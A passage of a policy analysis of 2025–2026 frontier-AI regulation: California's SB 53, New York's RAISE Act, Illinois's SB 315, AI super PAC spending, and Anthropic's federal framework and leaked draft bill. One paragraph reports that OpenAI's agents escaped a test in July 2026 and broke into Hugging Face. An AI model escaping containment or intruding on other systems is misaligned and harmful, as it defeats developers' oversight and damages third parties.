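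By contrast, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, warned Newsom in an August 2025 letter against regulation that would drive startups out of California. The letter did not name SB 53, but the bill was then before the Assembly. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, wrote that the letter was "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53 and AI policy generally".

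Brundage's language was harsh, but the warning about startups was misleading as far as SB 53 was concerned, because by then the bill applied only to developers with a 10^26 FLOP model and more than $100 million in revenue. Lehane's request would have done little for startups either. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, and OpenAI had done both. There was a reasonable case for sparing OpenAI the duplicate paperwork, since writing three versions of the same report makes nobody safer. The enacted law allows something similar for incident reports, if the state finds that a federal rule is at least as strict.

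### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 but still has no official list of the companies it covers. The law doesn't require developers to register, so each company decides for itself whether it has passed the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies should be subject to such rules among the choices California still has to make. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The state's first summary of incident reports and the Department of Technology's first advice on the law's definitions are due around the start of 2027.

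There also seems to be no public figure for what compliance has cost, and the best evidence is indirect. Twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models by December 2025, before the law took effect, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Most were giants such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but they also included Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and Magic, a small coding startup. If Magic could write a policy voluntarily, the task can't be ruinous for a well-funded company. But a voluntary policy is cheaper than one required by law, because nobody can fine a company for departing from it.

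The law's most visible failure involved OpenAI, which was far above both thresholds. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident, which Wiener considered a mistake. This is probably because the act counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured, or if the damage is catastrophic. The July 2025 version also included damage to property. Wiener narrowed the definition that September, in the same round of concessions that raised the revenue threshold.

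In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch, which he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, include independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. They could also reopen the dispute about small companies. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promises baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and mentions no revenue threshold. Newsom's office may have meant only frontier developers, since the announcement refers elsewhere to powerful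 models, but founders who remember the early drafts of SB 1047 will want to see that limit in the text.

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, followed on 7 December. It would toughen SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in the EU. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, wrote that its meaningful restrictions would fall only on frontier labs. But on the earlier assumptions, the computing needed to reach the new threshold costs about $14 million instead of $139 million, and a startup can raise $14 million. Whether AB 1 would burden such a startup depends mainly on whether legislators keep the $500 million revenue test.

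## New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and campaign spending

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. That version had no revenue test, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that added California's $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois adopted the same threshold in July 2026. Meanwhile, a group funded by AI investors had spent more than $8 million to keep one of the RAISE Act's sponsors out of Congress.

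### The version of June 2025

The New York State Legislature's bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), put its duties on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing, the same two tests as in the final SB 1047. A model distilled from a larger one that met that definition also counted if it had similar capabilities and cost more than $5 million in computing.

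Many startups can raise $5 million, which buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. But a startup that spent $6 million distilling one model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer, because its total spending would have been far below $100 million. It would have had to distill 17 such models before the duties applied. The clause mattered more for large companies, which could not avoid the law by releasing smaller copies of their own models.

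If a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer, whatever its size. The rule could have applied to a startup that bought a model cheaply from a bankrupt rival, though such cases would have been rare.

Large developers had to publish a safety plan before releasing a model, keep test results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Universities were exempt when doing academic research.

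### Andrew Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, who had also opposed SB 1047, criticized the RAISE Act in July. Ng (2025) wrote in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* that the act "would hamper open source without making anyone meaningfully safer", and called its requirements ambiguous and unreasonable. He also thought that lobbyists find it easiest to get anti-competitive rules passed while a technology is new and poorly understood, so he wanted Congress to pause state AI laws.

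Ng was right that the bill's important terms were vague. It didn't say how much risk was unreasonable or which safeguards were appropriate. The vagueness was harder on open-weight developers such as Meta, which had to judge before release how dangerous a model might become after others modified it.

Still, the bill was much easier on open-weight models than the early drafts of SB 1047 were. It had no shutdown requirement, and it required protection against theft only while a model was in the developer's control. If another person used the model to cause a disaster, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

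The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, could point to the bill's scope in response. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* described its requirements as limited to the "largest AI companies", those that had spent over $100 million on computing. That is a good reply to the concern that startups would have to write safety plans, but it doesn't fully answer Ng, because a startup that builds on free models also loses if a large company stops publishing them.

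The AI Alliance, the group backed by Meta and IBM, campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would not cover foreign developers and would give them an advantage over those in New York. But the bill covered any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a Chinese company that offered one to New Yorkers would have had the same legal duties as a local developer, though collecting a fine from it would have been harder.

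### What changed under Governor Hochul

Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger rules. According to the National Law Review, Hochul said she wanted a common benchmark with California.

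Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the new definition of a large frontier developer identical to California's. The amendment also removed the $100 million cost test for models, so some companies gained duties while others lost them. The hypothetical lab from the discussion of SB 53, with $20 million in sales and a $417 million training run, would lose duties. The other two companies below train their first model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP after the price of a chip-hour has fallen to $1.

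| Company | Duties in June 2025 text | Duties after amendment |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million revenue, $417 million run | All | Light |
| $50 million revenue, $69 million run | None | Light |
| $600 million revenue, $69 million run | None | All |

The light duties in the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are close to California's, but developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. As in California, the fines listed in the act apply only to large frontier developers. The amendment would therefore have added a little paperwork for a startup in the second row, although legislators and lawyers usually describe it as narrowing the law.

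The RAISE Act lost its distillation clause and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Dropping the ban removed much of what an open-weight developer had to fear. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that Hochul had wanted a flat $1 million. These were valuable concessions to Google, OpenAI and Meta, but most startups had never been exposed to the fines.

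Large companies did get new duties. They must file a disclosure statement every two years and help pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law.

### Illinois adds audits

SB 315 uses the same thresholds as the other two states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, to which Illinois added independent audits and a ban on local AI rules. The ban should help small companies a little, since they won't have to follow a separate AI ordinance in Chicago. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins.

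The California, New York and Illinois laws all cover the same developers, apart from differences in wording. As in California, a startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is outside New York's law if its own computing stays below the threshold. The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed is a bit less clear on this point because it leaves out the words that limit the count to the developer's own computing.

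Under that text, an outside firm with no financial stake in the developer checks each year whether the developer meets the act's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own safety plan. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. A company that crosses the revenue line for the first time has 90 days before the audit duty begins, which is short for a startup that has just become large. The revenue line matters more for audits than for most other duties because much of an audit's cost is fixed.

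OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, and the Illinois House passed it unanimously in May. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the endorsements as a sign that the leading companies didn't expect compliance to be burdensome. The bill's opponents included the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that represents small developers and is backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

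The American Innovators Network makes its general case in *Protecting California's Little Tech Innovators*, a page that invites people to join. It argues that startups lack the lawyers and lobbyists of "Big Tech", so vague or overly broad rules hit "Little Tech" first and consolidate power in the largest companies. It asks for rules that are "clear, scalable, and designed to encourage innovation". This would have been a fair warning about Colorado's 2024 act, but it fits SB 315 badly, because a two-part test with a $500 million threshold is about as scalable as a rule can be. The page also names no bill or threshold that a founder could check.

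### Leading the Future and the groups on the other side

Andreessen Horowitz also helped to launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, in August 2025. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). All $25 million the main committee raised in the first quarter came from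 Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

The network has an arm for each party and another, Build American AI, that campaigns on issues. Build American AI supported Illinois's SB 315 only after the House had passed it, so two groups with the same backer took opposite sides on a law that exempts nearly every startup.

The main group on the other side, Public First, supports state safety laws and has an arm for each party. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit in February 2026. The non-profit said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, reports that Anthropic's total had reached $40 million by November. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against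 politicians they considered too close to the AI industry. Their backers include AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

None of these groups is small. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. Much of this campaigning relied on arguments about startups, though startups gave very little of the money.

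### The campaign against Alex Bores

In 2026 Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its top target. An Associated Press report in Newsday attributed the attack to anger over his AI legislation.

Leading the Future's campaign against Bores said little about startups. When the super PAC announced its opposition in November 2025, its leaders warned that laws like his would slow American progress and help China. Some of its ads left out AI policy and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration authorities use. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the super PAC's donors, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Immigration enforcement was probably a more effective subject with Manhattan Democrats than small AI companies' compliance costs.

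Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and groups that favour AI rules spent $18 million to $19 million for him, most of it from Public First. In March each side gave Transformer a poll that seemed to show its ads working. The results differed so much that Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* described the effect of the spending as very unclear.

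Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores had 35% (Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026)). But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centers, so voters who disliked AI regulation gained nothing from Bores's defeat. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

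Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen him as his successor, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with $10 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, notes that Lasher had been expected to win.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, whose advocacy group Encode AI supports frontier regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and credited the backlash with bringing Bores close to victory (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Some backlash is plausible, since news coverage made Bores nationally known. But candidates who start a crowded race almost unknown often rise anyway, and Bores's allies spent more than twice as much for him as his opponents spent against him.

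### The November results

Both networks did well in the primaries. According to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

Such totals mean little, because a group can raise its success rate by supporting people who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this effect in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

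In the general election, Leading the Future again spent mostly on safe seats. By Gage's count, it entered three competitive races and lost them all. The most expensive was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, beat her after calling her "Data Center Darline". But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina's race as competitive among the three.

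The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and is going to Congress from San Francisco. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. Every politician that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost. Gage counts this as 11 out of 11, but the total is ten people because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists.

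### What the elections say about the startup argument

Sponsoring a frontier AI law did not end any legislator's career. Wiener and Lasher won their elections, and in Utah the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate seat after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Legislators who feared that the industry would spend against them have some reason to worry less.

The results are much weaker evidence about whether voters believe that regulation hurts small developers, because the campaigns rarely raised the question. In May, Leading the Future even endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needed regulating, for reasons such as privacy, jobs and the environment (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). A vote for one of them doesn't show whether the voter accepted the startup argument.

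Party also explains a great deal, and seems to have mattered at least as much as a candidate's position on AI. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November. Public First supported candidates of both parties because they favoured AI safeguards, but its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat the Republican supported by Public First. Public First's main Republican success, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, had help from Fairshake, which spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

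A super PAC's spending may also be meant to influence other politicians more than voters. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that the spending was partly a signal that a legislator who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input becomes a target. If the signal works, legislators would weaken bills or never introduce them, and this effect wouldn't be visible in election results. Hochul agreed to soften the RAISE Act about a month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. But the timing is weak evidence that the campaign influenced her, because California had just passed a law she could copy and the industry was also lobbying her directly.

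Finally, AI became a more important issue to voters during the year. In June, Rogelberg reported a survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. By November, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two polls used different questions, and Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. In local ballot measures, voters went against data centers 40 times out of 41. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also found that opposition to data centers had shaped important races. A Republican's loss that year might therefore have been due to electricity bills, the president's unpopularity or a weak campaign, which have little to do with New York's rules on which developers must write safety plans.

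## Anthropic and the accusation of regulatory capture

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built much of its reputation on asking governments to regulate frontier AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of using regulation to damage startups. He made a similar complaint a year later, after Politico published a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. By then safety advocates were attacking the same bill as too easy on Anthropic.

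### The exchange of October 2025

On 14 October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fears of where AI was heading.

Sacks offered no direct evidence of a strategy, and his claim about the effect on startups doesn't fit the state laws well. Two weeks earlier, California had enacted SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed partly because it exempted smaller companies. Of the state laws, Colorado's gave startups the most reason to complain, but it regulated uses of AI such as hiring, while Anthropic's campaign was about frontier models.

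In June 2025 Anthropic's Clark had also complained that New York's RAISE Act had unclear definitions and that its fines were a real risk to smaller companies. That was misleading, because the bill at that time covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The complaint is still hard to reconcile with a plan to burden startups.

In a polite reply to Sacks, Clark wrote that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation, that simple rules with a threshold to protect startups would help the whole industry, and that a federal standard would be best.

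A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a longer statement. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and said Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. In July 2025 the company had suggested exempting developers below roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them used its models.

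The point about customers is only partly convincing. Anthropic loses money when a startup that builds on Claude fails, but startups that train their own models or adapt free ones compete with Claude. A rule that made free models scarcer could hurt those competitors and bring Anthropic more startup customers. The exemption is a better answer because anyone can read it in the statute.

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". He is a partner at the investment firm Greylock, which had a stake in Anthropic. Sacks also came from venture capital, so both men had ties to companies that AI rules would affect. Hoffman's praise was about Anthropic's character and didn't address whether a particular rule would apply to a small firm.

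### What Anthropic asked for in June 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency rules, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report accidents. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that frontier models posed serious cybersecurity risks.

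Amodei compared frontier models to airliners and proposed a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. An outside evaluator would test each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The evaluator could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorised, inspected and held to standards.

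The company published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, with the essay. Anthropic (2026) recommended that its obligations apply only to a developer that meets both of two criteria:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Requiring companies to meet both criteria protects startups, because a small company that trains a large model meets only the first and so would have no duties. A company can meet the second criterion through either sales or research spending, which brings in companies that have few sales but spend heavily on research. California's law puts only light duties on such companies.

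The second criterion also counts only revenue from AI. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales that trains a model as an experiment would be exempt unless it earned a lot from AI or spent a lot on it. This avoids one of the problems that Bommasani and colleagues saw in tests based on a company's overall size.

The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often set higher compute thresholds than the EU does, so Anthropic was moving towards the European figure. The framework adds that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability might then make sense. That change would not harm startups if the size test stayed in place.

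### Would the draft sweep in most of Silicon Valley?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks responded the next day under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

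He was right that a training run of 10^25 FLOP is no longer at the frontier. A run of that size costs about $14 million now and will cost about $4 million in three years if chips keep getting cheaper at the recent pace. A bill with no other threshold would then cover many startups.

Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the size test. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as the framework translated into legislative language. If the draft kept the framework's definition of a covered developer, Sacks's forecast was greatly exaggerated. The table applies that definition to three hypothetical companies that train their own models.

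| Company | Compute test alone | Anthropic's framework | California's full duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million AI revenue, $60 million AI research | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Software company: 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million AI revenue | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Research lab: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 million AI revenue, $2 billion AI research | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

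The framework would probably cover few developers at present. Epoch AI's 2025 list of developers that had trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP had only twelve names. There are surely more now, but the newcomers would also have to meet the size threshold to be covered. For a company like Mistral, coverage would depend on the exact revenue figure.

In three years the compute criterion will exclude far fewer companies. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue that now builds on other developers' models could by then spend less than 1% of a year's revenue to train its own model that meets the criterion. It would then have the same duties as Google, though its model might be far behind the frontier. Sacks's "eventually" is fair for companies like this, of which there could be dozens. But "most of Silicon Valley" is still wrong, because most startups never come close to $500 million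 in revenue.

It would make little difference over that period if Congress indexed the $500 million threshold to inflation. At 3% a year, the threshold would rise only to about $546 million, and few companies would fall between the two figures.

The treatment of fine-tuning matters more. The framework's first criterion refers to developing models that "require" more than 10^25 FLOP, and it is unclear from that wording alone whose computing counts. If the original training run counts, the software company is covered as soon as it fine-tunes someone else's large open model, and Sacks's forecast would come true sooner for firms of that size. Congress could prevent this by counting only the developer's own computing, as California does.

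Congress could also raise the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as in California. On the same assumptions, such a run would still cost about $41 million in three years. The change would keep many successful software companies outside the rules for longer, but it would also miss some capable models. Anthropic would lose nothing, since it is far above both thresholds, so its response to such an amendment would be some evidence of its motives.

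Anthropic's revenue test was less of a threat to startups than the one in a rival House proposal. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes that June draft as imposing some duties on frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, a tenth of Anthropic's threshold.

### The complaint that the draft was too weak

Safety advocates thought the leaked draft would protect Anthropic from the government, nearly the opposite of Sacks's conclusion. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the main provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's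 control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

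The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. The developer could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim found this indefensible for a company whose co-founder thought AI might fully automate its own improvement within a year.

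These provisions differ from what Amodei had proposed in public four months earlier:

| Subject | Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators | Government authorises and inspects them | They certify themselves |
| Standards for testing | Evaluators follow certain standards | Commerce Department may not set them |
| Blocking a model | If it falls short of high safety standards | If a court finds an imminent risk of catastrophe |
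| Dangers that justify blocking | Four, including automated research | Three, without automated research |

Every difference in the table makes the rules easier on developers of frontier models. Hashim praised the draft's security requirements and its treatment of containment failures and automated research, all of which he thought improved on the main House bill. But he concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

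Some people objected to a company writing the bill at all. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accused Anthropic of "trying to write its own laws" and dismissed as a bad joke the idea that the bill would let the government prevent catastrophes. Merchant, a longtime critic of the technology industry, was concerned with who should govern AI rather than with startups.

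### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days, Cimino promised to revise part of it.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see how the framework would look as a bill. He said that federal law should override state AI safety laws only narrowly and in return for a strong national standard. He also said that Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

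Cimino promised only further discussion about blocking models. He compared the court procedure to emergency powers in workplace safety, and argued that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that officials using those workplace powers can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Cimino also noted that the draft's definition of catastrophe came from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to review the definition.

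Neither man's argument in this exchange was about small companies. Cimino's four main criticisms concerned state laws, blocking, the definition of catastrophe and updating the rules, and did not include Sacks's complaint about startups.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on 7 December Amodei acknowledged mistakes, said his team had gone beyond its task, and admitted that he had not read the text. That may explain why the draft differed from his essay. But it is a poor excuse for a company that wants Congress to trust its advice, and it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's early defence of the contents.

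### What would count as evidence of capture

Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting heavy rules to hold back competitors, while the safety advocates accused it of wanting weak rules to protect itself. Economists call both regulatory capture, but a provision that supports one accusation is often evidence against the other.

Under the framework's size test, a typical startup would pay nothing directly. Among the companies it covers, fixed costs would take the largest share of revenue from the smallest. If testing and security cost $10 million a year whatever the company's size, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. Such a cost would have little effect on Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). If the framework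 gave Anthropic a competitive advantage, the companies most likely to lose out would be those just above the threshold.

The leaked draft would have reduced even this advantage. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want strict, expensive audits by licensed evaluators, but Bullock predicted that the draft would produce cheap ones. This is the safety advocates' best complaint, and it is also a good reason to doubt Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture.

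Anthropic wrote the draft, which shows that it had access to legislators. But companies and advocacy groups of all kinds give legislators draft language, and Cimino and Amodei both said that congressional offices had asked for this draft. A company's authorship is a reason to read a bill closely, but it doesn't show whom the bill favors. The comparison with Amodei's essay is better evidence of that.

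The draft's confidentiality is more troubling, because startups could not comment on it until Politico obtained it, even though the exact wording of its definitions would determine which of them it covered. They could comment on the framework because Anthropic had published it.

Anthropic gave up little by supporting the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Mandatory outside testing and a government power to block its models would cost it much more, since a frontier company could lose a great deal of revenue if a release were blocked. The June framework is therefore better evidence than the endorsement of SB 53 that Anthropic sincerely supports rules that bind it. The October draft weakened that evidence because it made blocking a model so difficult.

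The draft federal law would have preempted, or overridden, state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including parts of laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. Hashim reports that it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have gained one set of rules and fewer officials able to stop its products, as would OpenAI and Google. Most startups would have gained or lost little, because the state frontier laws already exempt them.

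Anthropic's earlier record on preemption is in its favour. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei argued in June 2025 against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws and wanted Congress to write transparency rules instead. A year later, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026), the company told Congress not to override state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. A company interested only in escaping regulation could have supported the freeze. However, many safety advocates did not consider the October draft rigorous.

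### The best case for each side

The best argument for Sacks's charge is that Anthropic could benefit from regulation without any secret strategy, while believing everything it says about safety. A government power to block or reverse a release threatens developers of open-weight models more than it threatens Anthropic, whose models are closed. If that power led a company like Meta, which is too large for any plausible size test to exempt, to stop publishing its models' parameters, some startups that relied on them would become Anthropic's customers.

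This is a real risk, but the leaked draft would have reduced it, because a government that must prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent would rarely stop a release.

In Anthropic's defence, it repeatedly asked legislators to exempt small companies, at thresholds that would exempt nearly all of them. It proposed binding duties for itself and opposed a freeze that would have spared it from state regulation. A company that mainly wanted to keep startups out would have done better to seek a licence requirement for every developer. It could also have stayed silent when legislators left out a size test.

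The case that Anthropic was protecting itself from regulators is stronger, because it rests on the draft's text. The company had reasons other than profit to fear the government. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that, when Anthropic published the framework, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and an unexpected order to withdraw a model could be very costly for a listed company. Amodei's essay had asked for safeguards against political favouritism, and a court hearing is an ordinary safeguard of that kind.

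Those reasons can justify letting a judge review an order to block a model, but not letting evaluators certify themselves or permanently barring the Commerce Department from setting standards for them. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic could misuse a licensing power, but Congress could limit that by requiring published standards and giving evaluators a right to appeal.

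## Federal preemption and the FRONTIER Act

Since 2025, investors, AI companies and some members of Congress have wanted a federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws, often because they think startups can't cope with different rules in every state. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a ban on enforcing state AI laws. A year later, six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate frontier developers nationally and override far fewer state rules than the ban would have.

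### Why different state rules cost small companies more

The argument for preemption builds on the fixed-cost argument. A startup that sells software online may have customers in many states within weeks, and it has to learn each state's rules before it knows whether they apply. Suppose complying with one state's AI law costs $20,000 a year. If ten states pass different laws, each with the same compliance cost, a company would spend $200,000 a year, which is 20% of revenue for a company with $1 million in annual sales and 0.04% for one with $500 million.

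The cost of complying with state AI laws depends on the number of different rules, not the number of states. If ten states pass identical laws, one set of documents will do for all ten. States have come close to this for frontier models, because New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California.

Laws on the use of AI differ much more. Colorado's new law can cover software that assists an important decision, whereas California's rules cover similar software only if it replaces human judgement, or nearly does. A startup whose product ranks job applicants for a manager to choose from could therefore have duties in Colorado but none in California, even if it met California's size threshold.

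### The moratorium and the constitutional argument

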